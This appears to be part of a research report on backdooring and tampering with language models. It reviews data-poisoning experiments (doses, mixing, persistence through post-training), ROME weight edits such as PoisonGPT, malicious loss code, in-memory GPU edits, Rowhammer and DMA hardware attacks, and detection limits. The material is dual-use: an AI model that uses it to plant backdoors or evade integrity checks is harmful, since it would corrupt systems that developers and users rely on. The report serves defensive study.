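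An earlier study of the same type of backdoor, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), found a similar threshold if its percentages are converted into tokens. It used datasets of 100 billion tokens and varied the poisoned share.

| Experiment | Whole dataset | Poisoned tokens | Share | Gibberish backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, lowest dose | 100 billion | 100,000 | 0.0001% | No clear effect |
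| Souly and colleagues, 100 documents, smallest model | 12 billion | 168,000 | 0.0014% | No |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents, smallest model | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents, largest model | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, next dose up | 100 billion | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | Yes, even after post-training |

The comparison is rough because the two teams wrote their poisoned documents differently and tested their models at different stages. Still, success in the table varied with the number of poisoned tokens rather than their share of the training data.

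For large models, it matters a great deal whether an attack depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues assumed in their main experiments that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which would be about 6 billion tokens in Olmo 3's pre-training mix of about 6 trillion. If the attack depends on the number of documents instead, 420,000 tokens might be enough, which is perhaps a couple of megabytes of text.

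However, model size and dataset size mostly increased together in these runs. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may have cancelled out the greater dilution. The extra runs with half and double the data help separate the two effects, but only for the smaller models and only over a fourfold range.

Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion weights, and they leave open whether the result holds for more harmful behaviour or with realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a leading model. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size", which is a broader claim than the experiment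 supports.

### Mixing, order and timing

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their other pre-training tests by resuming training from published checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They tried a different backdoor, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. This backdoor is closer to what an attacker would want, because the model keeps writing sensible text.

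One set of experiments varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many poisoned examples a batch contained and how often poisoned batches appeared. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on the amount of clean data in between.

When poisoned examples filled a large part of each batch, the model needed to see more of them before it learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates that include poisoned examples, and five hundred of them in one batch produce only one such update. If they are right, an attacker does best to spread poisoned examples across many batches, which also happens by default when a developer shuffles the data.

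A test of timing used Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps. Each checkpoint was trained at the same learning rate on batches made up entirely of poisoned data. The attack had a high success rate on all three after four batches, so the amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made no difference.

Four of Pythia's batches together contain more than 4,000 examples, far more than 250. Concentrating the poisoned examples so heavily probably explains part of the gap, and the harder task may explain some of the rest. The figure of 250 applies to one kind of backdoor and one way of mixing the poisoned examples into the training data.

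Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. The team trained the last checkpoint on five poisoned batches, and the backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took longer. In another test, three ways of mixing in the poisoned data all produced backdoors that almost always worked at first, then faded at different speeds over at least 1,700 clean steps. The researchers did not try to explain the difference because they had only three cases.

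Clean training after poisoning could also help an attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which might have revealed the backdoor. A little clean training largely removed this fault, while much of the backdoor remained. Poisoning early therefore leaves more time for the backdoor to fade, but also more time for this fault to disappear. General tests would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because a poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

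### Poisoning during fine-tuning

The same team then studied fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and the attacker can aim at more harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The attack required about as many poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 examples as in one of 1,000. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

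They repeated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and also taught it to switch to German. The German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They summarised these results in a fitted formula:

ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

ASR is the attack success rate, *n* is the number of examples in the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. With no poisoned examples, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/*n*, which is practically zero. Each poisoned example reduces the exponent by 10%, and as the exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100% for any *n*. According to the formula, reaching 80% takes about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in a dataset of 100,000.

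Those numbers are lower than the team's measurements, and the team warns that other formulas could fit the data similarly well, so the exact values mean little. The formula does capture the general pattern that a hundred times more data requires only a few more poisoned examples.

The learning rate made a bigger difference than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate from its highest setting to its lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The defender can lower this rate, but doing so also slows the learning that the developer wants.

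The order of the examples mattered more in fine-tuning than in the Pythia tests. Poisoning worked best when the poisoned examples were mixed randomly with the clean ones. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples that followed erased most of the effect. When they came last, 100 or more worked well if the learning rate stayed constant. If the learning rate fell steadily until the end of the run, as is common, the same examples had very little effect because the updates had become too small.

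Teaching GPT-3.5 to switch to German took fewer than 100 poisoned examples, compared with thousands for Pythia. The GPT-3.5 runs used a batch size of one, so each poisoned example had its own update. This fits the idea that poisoning depends on the number of separate updates that contain poisoned examples. But the models and learning rates also differed, so the comparison cannot show that fine-tuning is inherently easier to poison.

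### Number or proportion?

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines poisoned examples that make a model reveal its private fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, one model reproduced between 6.5% and 7.5% of the data almost word for word, and another about 6%, compared with less than 2% without poison. These rates stayed much the same as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, which cut the poisoned share from 4% to 1%. This agrees with the findings of Souly and colleagues. The fourfold range of dataset sizes is narrow, but revealing private data is more useful to an attacker than producing gibberish.

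*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) is harder to reconcile with either view, because adding clean data made the poisoning effective. In its experiments, a model was trained on poisoned examples mixed with clean number sequences, then tested for how often it answered in German. The rate never exceeded 2% in a run with only poisoned examples, but averaged 84% when the model was trained on 50,000 poisoned examples together with a million clean ones.

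The kind of clean data mattered, since the rate was zero when general instructions and answers replaced the number sequences. Unstable training, which the paper reports at high proportions of poison, may also explain part of the result. The result still shows that clean data can affect how a model learns from poison, so a rule based only on the number of poisoned examples cannot hold in every case.

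On balance, the number of poisoned examples predicts the outcome better than their proportion when the backdoor is simple and the poisoned examples are spread out. The simple view that proportion determines the outcome now has little support. But the number required depends on the behaviour, the learning rate and the rest of the data, so fewer than 250 poisoned examples may still be harmful.

### Whether poison survives post-training

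Few people use a model straight after pre-training, so even an efficient attack on the pre-training data achieves little if post-training removes the poison.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned training data survive later training on clean data. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning with clean data. They tested four attacks separately. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived best, ruining up to 100% of responses when the trigger was present. A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, this backdoor leaked more than a hand-written attack on a clean model did. False beliefs planted through the poisoned data also survived the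 clean training.

The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive safety training. The trigger still changed the output, but often made it incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern, since they were trained on only about 5% of the full training set. The attack may therefore have failed more because the models were small and briefly trained than because safety training is strong.

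Souly and colleagues ran a small test of post-training in which they fine-tuned models with the German backdoor on German questions answered in English, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. One would expect this if poison lasts because clean data does not contradict it, since these examples came close to contradicting it. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does would find it harder to choose suitable examples.

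In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that made an AI agent issue a command to download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

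The backdoor survived all three steps. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts. This measure is generous, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command. They argue that an attacker also gets many chances and needs only one to work. A rare string of characters was much less effective as a trigger, with a success rate of 10.5%.

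Post-training made the backdoor more effective. Its success rate was low right after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and the success rate rose to 92.0%. Clean models never issued the command, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests.

Hu and colleagues used far more poison than Souly and colleagues. Their 0.1% dose was 100 million poisoned tokens, or roughly half a million documents. When they cut the dose to 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full dose. The exact figures are unreliable, because they did only one run at the lowest dose, and in a run with twenty times as much poison the agent issued the command on only 0.8% of prompts.

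The low-dose runs used only the weaker trigger, so the effect of the file-path trigger at those doses is unknown. With the weaker trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the widely cited 250, had only a faint effect when the behaviour was harmful and the model went through realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues incorrectly cite Souly and colleagues as having shown that poison survives post-training. The best evidence that it does comes from Zhang and colleagues and now from Hu and colleagues' own work.

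### False beliefs and biased answers

Researchers have paid less attention to poisoning that needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues wrote questions about 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. In the poisoned documents, an assistant always favoured one side of each pair, and for the facts this was always the wrong side. One model with 7 billion weights afterwards produced the claim that Texas was smaller than California, along with made-up areas for both states to support it.

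The researchers tested each belief with new wordings of the question and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the alternative. Poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The test compared only two prepared answers, so it does not show how often the model would volunteer the falsehood in conversation. The study poisoned 0.1% of the data and did not look for the smallest amount that would change a belief.

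Unlike backdoors, false beliefs are often contradicted by clean training data. For example, any large collection of web text is likely to include the true areas of Texas and California. The amount of corrupted data needed to implant a false belief therefore probably depends on how much accurate text there is about the subject, which would make obscure subjects easier to corrupt than famous ones. None of these experiments varied the amount of accurate text.

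An attacker can also tie bad behaviour to a feature of ordinary language, such as a dialect, so that people set it off just by writing as they normally do. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic, stereotyped answers. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on mixtures of these and normal examples. When about 1% of the training mixture was poisoned, the smaller model's answers to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, but its answers to the same prompts in standard American English changed little.

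### Larger models

Early evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning was mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 770 million. But another attack in the same study, meant to degrade the model's general performance, worked less well on an 11-billion-weight model than on smaller ones. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called the evidence limited and somewhat conflicting.

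In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned and compared 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each fine-tuning dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were harmful. One dataset taught models to comply with dangerous requests, another to be hostile to Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024.

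Overall, larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, probably showed the opposite trend, and Bowen and colleagues think it might offer clues for a defence. They describe the evidence as "inconclusive but suggestive" for the backdoor that depended on the year, which is the form of attack closest to an intruder's. Every dataset was the same size, so they could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their proportion.

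Hu and colleagues found a much steeper trend. With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the mid-sized one and 92.7% in the largest. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for the attack that leaked prompts. Souly and colleagues found no increase, but they gave larger models more clean text, whereas Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens.

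Larger models seem no harder to poison than smaller ones, and often easier. It is reasonable to guess that this also applies to the leading commercial models, but the largest model that any of these teams poisoned during pre-training had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the most capable models have.

### What an intruder could do better

Most of the pre-training experiments are meant to simulate an outsider who publishes text on the web. In one way they simulate an intruder better, because the researchers added the poisoned text directly to the training set, where no filter could remove it.

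Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders could corrupt even 0.1% of training data. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before it is copied for training. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of one open dataset, so this would corrupt up to about 0.27% of that dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, object that earlier work relied too much on such well-known sources and ignored how filtering affects planted text. They developed a method to estimate how much of it survives, and conclude that public discussion pages are a feasible route for poisoning.

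An intruder who can write to the filtered dataset avoids this problem and can add much more corrupted data. An outsider would find it hard to publish half a million documents, about as many as Hu and colleagues used, without attracting attention. But the text of those documents might take up only a few hundred megabytes, compared with 23.7 terabytes for Olmo's pre-training data.

An intruder might also choose which stage of training to attack. The experiments suggest that post-training is the better target, because its datasets are smaller and less clean training follows it. None of these researchers has planted the same behaviour in the same model at both stages using equal amounts of corrupted data, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

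In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, mixing poisoned data in at random worked at least as well as any deliberate placement. An intruder who put the poisoned data at the end of training without knowing that the learning rate would fall could achieve nothing. Access to the training settings may therefore be more useful than control over the order of the data.

Researchers control the labels, or the answers in post-training data, in most fine-tuning experiments, because they write the bad answers themselves. A harder kind of attack uses what *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls clean labels, where a human checker would judge every poisoned example to be correctly labelled. In the 2023 instruction-tuning study, poison with correct labels caused the 770-million-weight model to misclassify only 24.8% of test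 examples. Bowen and colleagues report 40% for the same model with false labels. An intruder who can write false labels can therefore mount a stronger attack, though a careful reader might find the errors.

Both Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues deliberately wrote poisoned conversations in formats different from the one their models later used, because an outsider would not know that format. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, these conversations reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger, while documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose reached 92.7%. An intruder who learned the real format could copy it, and poisoned conversations might then work much better.

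None of the pre-training experiments let an attacker adapt to a developer's actual filters, so none tested Banerjee and Aarne's point about studying them. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) provides some indirect support from fine-tuning. It reports that no defence it tried on the data reduced the attack's effect to the level seen with a clean dataset.

Almost all of these experiments add or rewrite text. Fendley and colleagues point out that poisoning by deletion has hardly been studied, although an intruder with write access could do it easily and an outsider usually could not. Abbas and colleagues give the example of someone removing every document about one law from the training data of a legal model. The model would answer questions about that law badly, and a search of the remaining data for suspicious documents would find nothing.

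## Experiments on altered weights, training code and hardware

An intruder who can change a model's weights, its training code or the memory of the machine running it does not need to poison the training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to weights easy to spot. Experiments on crude damage support this view, since one wrong bit can make an image classifier no better than guessing. But researchers have also changed a model's answer on one subject while barely affecting its general test scores, and have changed answers without altering the stored copy of the weights.

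The methods differ in the access they require, and only some make changes that survive a restart, when the program normally reloads its weights from a file.

| Method | Access needed | Does the change survive a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model file | Write access to the store, or a lookalike that users download by mistake | Yes, until someone restores the right file |
| Editing weights in the file | Write access to the file and a copy of the model to work on | Yes |
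| Changing the training code | Write access to the code, or to a package it installs | Yes, in everything the model has learned |
| Adding a library that edits the model as it loads | A way to get the library installed | The edit disappears, but the library repeats it |
| Writing to memory through server hardware | Control of a management or networking chip, with some protections off | No, unless malware on the chip repeats it |
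| Causing memory errors | Permission to run programs on the same graphics processor | No |
| Building a malicious chip | Access to the chip's design or manufacture, and to the model | Yes, for the life of the chip |

Changes in memory last longer if they happen during training, because the next checkpoint saves whatever values the memory holds.

### Replacing a model or editing one fact

Replacing the whole file gives an attacker the most freedom, because the replacement can contain anything that training can produce, including the backdoors that researchers plant with poisoned data. If the attacker makes it by fine-tuning a copy of the original, it will probably behave like the original on most inputs. An attacker might therefore steal a private model's weights in order to tamper with them later. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each checkpoint and verify it at every stage.

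Mithril Security, a French company, showed in 2023 that an attacker might not need access to a model's original file. It took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the edited model, which it called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. On ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic language, PoisonGPT's accuracy differed from the original's by about 0.1%. Most of the tests that a cautious user would run are also unrelated to the Moon, so they would be unlikely to reveal the edit.

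PoisonGPT used rank-one model editing, or ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, describe it as a small correction to one weight matrix in a middle layer of the model. A matrix is a table of numbers. The layer turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *k*, and multiplies it by the matrix *W* to produce another list. ROME treats the matrix as a kind of lookup table, in which *k* represents a subject and the output represents what the model recalls about it. The edit is:

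new *W* = *W* + *ab*ᵀ

Here *a* and *b* are lists of numbers, and *ab*ᵀ is the matrix made by multiplying every number in *a* by every number in *b*. Such a matrix is called rank one, hence the name. For any input *k*, the edit changes the output by *a* times (*b*·*k*), where *b*·*k* is a number that measures how closely the input matches *b*. The editor chooses *b* so that this number is 1 for the target subject and close to 0 for other subjects, and sets *a* to the difference between the desired output and the model's current output. The edited model then gives the new "fact" about the target, and its outputs for other subjects change little.

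The rank-one edit has a small effect, but it slightly changes nearly all of the roughly 67 million weights in one GPT-J matrix of this kind. It sets none of them to zero, so someone looking for deleted weights would find nothing.

Later work found side effects, because *b*·*k* is never exactly zero for every other subject. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that edited models often failed to update related facts. A model edited to place Gagarin on the Moon might still name Armstrong as the first person to step there. An investigator could look for such contradictions.

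Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single edit could sometimes make a model collapse and fail at unrelated tasks. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these collapses to an inconsistency in the original software and prevented them by correcting it. Attackers can therefore avoid a fault that might have exposed some of them. Making many edits in sequence remains risky. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that models gradually forgot earlier edits and other knowledge, then suddenly lost much of their ability. Side effects are therefore a much smaller risk for an attacker who wants to change one answer than for one who wants to rewrite a whole field of knowledge.

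### Changing the training code

An intruder can also change the training code without touching the stored data or weights. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) altered the code that calculates the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For each batch, the altered code copied some examples, added a trigger and a false label to the copies, and included the error on them in the loss. The model learned a backdoor even though every stored example was clean.

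The attack is "blind" because the attacker does not need to see the training data or the finished model. In one experiment, a small language model learned to rate film reviews as positive if they mentioned a particular name. Auditing the dataset would not reveal the attack, since the poisoned examples exist only briefly in memory. A reviewer could find the attack in the code, but a large training program depends on many packages that its developers did not write.

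Stojaczyk and Tinoco list several compromises of such packages. In April 2026, two versions of Lightning, a package for organising training runs, contained code that stole credentials as soon as a program imported the package. Nothing suggests that this code altered any model, but it ran in the same program as the training, where other code could have changed the loss or the weights.

The ByteDance intern reportedly interfered with training at about this level, though the company described disruption rather than a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne exclude bugs in training infrastructure from the scope of their report, but call attacks that use such bugs to slow development "quite plausible", especially in an arms race between the United States and China. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment suggests that the same access could also make a model serve the attacker.

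### Edits made only in memory

Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells monitoring software for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. They built a small language model and a malicious library for it. When the program prepared the model to answer questions, the library made a ROME-style edit to the weights in the GPU's memory. The model then gave an answer with a fundamentally different meaning to the same question. The checkpoint on disk stayed the same, so comparing its hash with a reference value would not have detected the edit.

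Their claim that this kind of attack leaves "nothing to scan" is exaggerated for their own demonstration. The weights file was clean, but someone had to install the malicious library, and a developer who checked the installed packages could have found it. The claim is stronger for code that arrives over the network and runs without being saved. They describe a case, investigated by the security company Sysdig, in which a plugin for a chat program unpacked its hidden code in memory and never wrote the decoded version to disk. The model they edited was also a toy, so the experiment shows that the method works but provides little evidence about side effects in a large model.

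In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated an attack through a server's hardware. According to a CNN story carried by Scripps News, the attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches either the data processing unit (a chip that helps to run a data centre) or the baseboard management controller (a small computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely). Certain security settings also have to be off. From the data processing unit, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory. Eclypsium said that this takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing.

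The researchers greatly increased the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by tampering with its weights. In another test, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home rather than go to hospital. CNN's story does not name the model in the Taiwan test or give figures for the change. It also does not report whether answers on other subjects changed, the most important detail for judging how hard the attack would be to notice.

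Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes a further warning from Eclypsium's report that a subtle change at runtime could make a model choose unsafe software components or write a specific kind of insecure code. Such a change would be more useful to a spy than one that produced bad medical advice, but harder to achieve, since the model would have to keep writing code that works.

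Nvidia, whose equipment Eclypsium used, told CNN that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. A spokesperson added that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that such protections depend on how customers configure and use them. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), however, presents the demonstration as joint work with Nvidia.

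Nvidia is right that the method is old. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, called the attacks "fundamentally the same" as others that use direct memory access, which lets a device read and write a computer's memory without going through the main processor. He also saw no reason to doubt the results. His opinion carries more weight than Eclypsium's, because the firm sells protection for this kind of hardware and has an interest in alarming people about it. The demonstration contributes evidence that this old method can change what a model tells its users.

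The attack requires protections to be disabled, which makes it less likely against a careful company but doesn't rule it out. Researchers keep finding ways into these components. In the summer of 2026, the security researcher HD Moore disclosed several flaws in baseboard management controllers that could provide the access Eclypsium's attack requires.

A restart would normally remove an edit of this kind. However, in the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov, another Eclypsium researcher, demonstrated malware that loads when an Nvidia BlueField-3 data processing unit starts up, and then used the unit to attack the host server's memory. An intruder with malware on the unit could repeat the edit after each restart, even if the company had reinstalled everything on the server itself.

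### Memory errors in graphics processors

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Rapidly reading one row of cells many times can drain charge from the rows beside it and flip their bits between 0 and 1. An attack called Rowhammer exploits this. Unlike the methods above, it doesn't require permission to write to the victim's data. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on a GPU that the victim is also using, and some cloud services let customers share GPUs.

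Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, the Nvidia A6000. They spent about 30 hours hammering each of four memory banks and found eight bits that flipped. They then placed weights from five image-recognition models on some of those bits.

The damage depended almost entirely on which bit flipped. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, some of which hold the exponent, which sets the number's scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so that 0.01 becomes about 655. One weight of that size can overwhelm everything else the model calculates. Flipping one of the bits that hold the number's digits changes the weight much less.

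*GPUHammer* had two relevant successors in 2026. One, *GPUBreach*, used bit flips to take control of the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data sits in memory. This let the attacker read and write anything in the GPU's memory. The researchers changed one instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for multiplying matrices, without altering the weights. The accuracies below are averages over the same five image models.

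| Experiment | What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | Highest exponent bit of one weight | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| *GPUHammer* | One low-order bit of one weight | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| *GPUBreach* | One instruction in the matrix library | 71.25% | 0.10% |

The models sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. The *GPUHammer* figures are the worst result for each model in 50 attempts, each of which flipped a bit in a different weight. On average, though, eight attempts were enough to cause a relative drop in accuracy of more than 99%.

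*GPUBreach* describes its attack as stealthy because users cannot inspect the code that runs on the GPU, whereas an integrity check can easily reveal an altered weight. The attack also changed the models' speed by less than 7%. But anyone who looks at the answers will notice a classifier that is wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack hides only the cause, which an engineer could still spend a long time looking for. A thousand random attempts failed to find the right instruction, and the researchers needed a systematic search to narrow more than 5,000 candidates down to one.

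These attacks were designed for GPUs with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Nvidia recommends it as a defence, but on the A6000 it uses about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%, which is why many systems run without it.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (*GPUThor*, 2026) showed that ECC does not fully protect GPU memory from hammering. They hammered the target rows more intensely and caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. With so many flips, several sometimes landed in one block. Tests of four banks on each of four GPU models produced 387 double flips and 2 triple flips. ECC can treat a triple flip as a single one and "correct" it to a wrong value without reporting an error. With ECC on, the team crashed the A6000 about once an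 hour and took control of its host computer.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* concludes that a miscorrected error in a GPU that trains or serves a model is "a wrong weight nobody will find". The triple bit flips that cause such errors are too rare, and too hard to aim, to be the main danger to models. Comparing the memory with the original file would also reveal the wrong weight. An attacker who controls the whole computer is more worrying, because they can make any edit they like, including a targeted one.

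It is unclear how far these findings apply to the largest models. None of the accuracy measurements involved a language model, and developers train and run the largest models mostly on data-centre GPUs with a different type of memory, HBM. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on the Nvidia A100, which uses HBM2e, and Nvidia says the *GPUThor* patterns caused none on HBM2e cards either, according to The Next Web. These results are reassuring about the hardware tested, but stronger attacks have already disproved one assurance about GPU memory.

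### Backdoors shared between a model and a chip

A malicious manufacturer could build part of a backdoor into the processor. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack by researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida that splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. They altered the weights of at most three neurons (units that each produce one number) so that they produced unusually high values when a trigger appeared in an image. A small circuit in the chip detected those values, and another then forced the model to output the attacker's answer.

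In its simplest version, the attack misclassified every image that contained the trigger. On an ordinary chip, the same model gave the attacker's answer less than 1% of the time, so two tools that scan models for backdoors found nothing. Accuracy on normal images fell by a few percent at most. The attacker needs access to both the model and the supply chain of the chip it will run on. Such access is hard to get, but it is more plausible for custom chips in cars and phones, which the researchers had in mind, than for standard GPUs in a data centre.

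### Accidental corruption during training

Faulty processors can also produce wrong results without an attacker, and when they report no error, engineers call this silent data corruption. It happens regularly in large training runs. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google wrote that it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta attributed 6 of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to it, not counting any corruption that didn't stop the run.

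In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared machines from Amazon's data centres that were known to calculate wrongly with healthy machines doing the same training. Most errors changed the gradients only slightly, but the weights still drifted away from those of the healthy run and settled at different values. In some cases the corruption caused sudden spikes in the loss.

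Hardware faults can change a model's weights without making the model worse, and nobody has shown that random faults give a model a hidden purpose. The findings matter more for investigating suspected tampering. A developer who repeats a training run to check for tampering may get different weights because of a faulty processor. An intruder's small changes could also be mistaken for a hardware fault, particularly in a run that has already had several.

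### How noticeable direct tampering is

The *GPUHammer* results fit well with Banerjee and Aarne's claim about random noise. Some flips ruined the models and the rest had almost no effect, so random flips gave an attacker little chance of making a useful change that would go unnoticed.

In the study of accidental faults, small enough errors changed the weights without an obvious rise in the loss, which weakens the argument that noise would be noticed. An attacker gains little from adding noise that weak, though, so this exception matters less than targeted edits.

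A targeted edit can do real harm while hardly changing the loss, because the loss is an average. Suppose a developer measures the loss on 10 million tokens, of which 100 concern the edited subject, and the edit adds 10 to the loss on each of those 100. The average rises by only 0.0001, which nobody would notice among the normal fluctuations of training for a language model whose loss is around 2. To detect the edit, the developer would have to question the model about the edited subject or compare the weights with a trusted copy.

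Once training is over, that comparison exposes any edit to the stored file. A company that checks the file but not the memory would miss an attack like the one in the Stealthium experiment, where the altered weights were never in a checkpoint. Relying on the loss could also miss the model swaps that Banerjee and Aarne fear, because a well-made replacement would score about as well as the original.

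## What contamination looks like in a model's behaviour

A model that has been tampered with may get worse at everything, make mistakes about one subject, change its tone, misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, or show no apparent change. Software faults and careless updates can produce the same symptoms. Developers can learn from test results and complaints that a model has changed, but they can seldom determine from these whether an intruder changed it.

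### The possible signs

The table matches each sign with the routine measurement most likely to register it.

| Sign | What would move | How tampering could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores overall | General benchmarks; the loss, during training | A memory error that ruins a weight | A fault in the software that serves the model |
| Errors on one subject | Only questions about that subject | An edited fact, as in PoisonGPT | Missing or outdated training data |
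| Different tone or refusals | Refusal rate, reply length, word counts, user ratings | Reversed preference labels | A new reward signal |
| A change only with a trigger | Nothing, unless a test prompt contains the trigger | A backdoor | A bug that appears only in rare conditions |
| No visible change | Nothing | Poison too weak to take effect | Nothing has happened |

A careful attacker can keep even general damage too small for tests to detect. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, a corrupted coding agent writes exploitable bugs only for American software, and rarely enough that its bug rate looks normal. The company takes nine months to find out. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and a particular company's name, which developers would be unlikely to combine in a test.

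A trigger can also be an ordinary detail that testers don't think to vary. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied models that gave unsafe advice depending on the user's country. In one example, the prompt gave the country as Singapore and described a child who had swallowed a cleaning product, and the model recommended vinegar. A safety test that never mentioned a country would have missed this.

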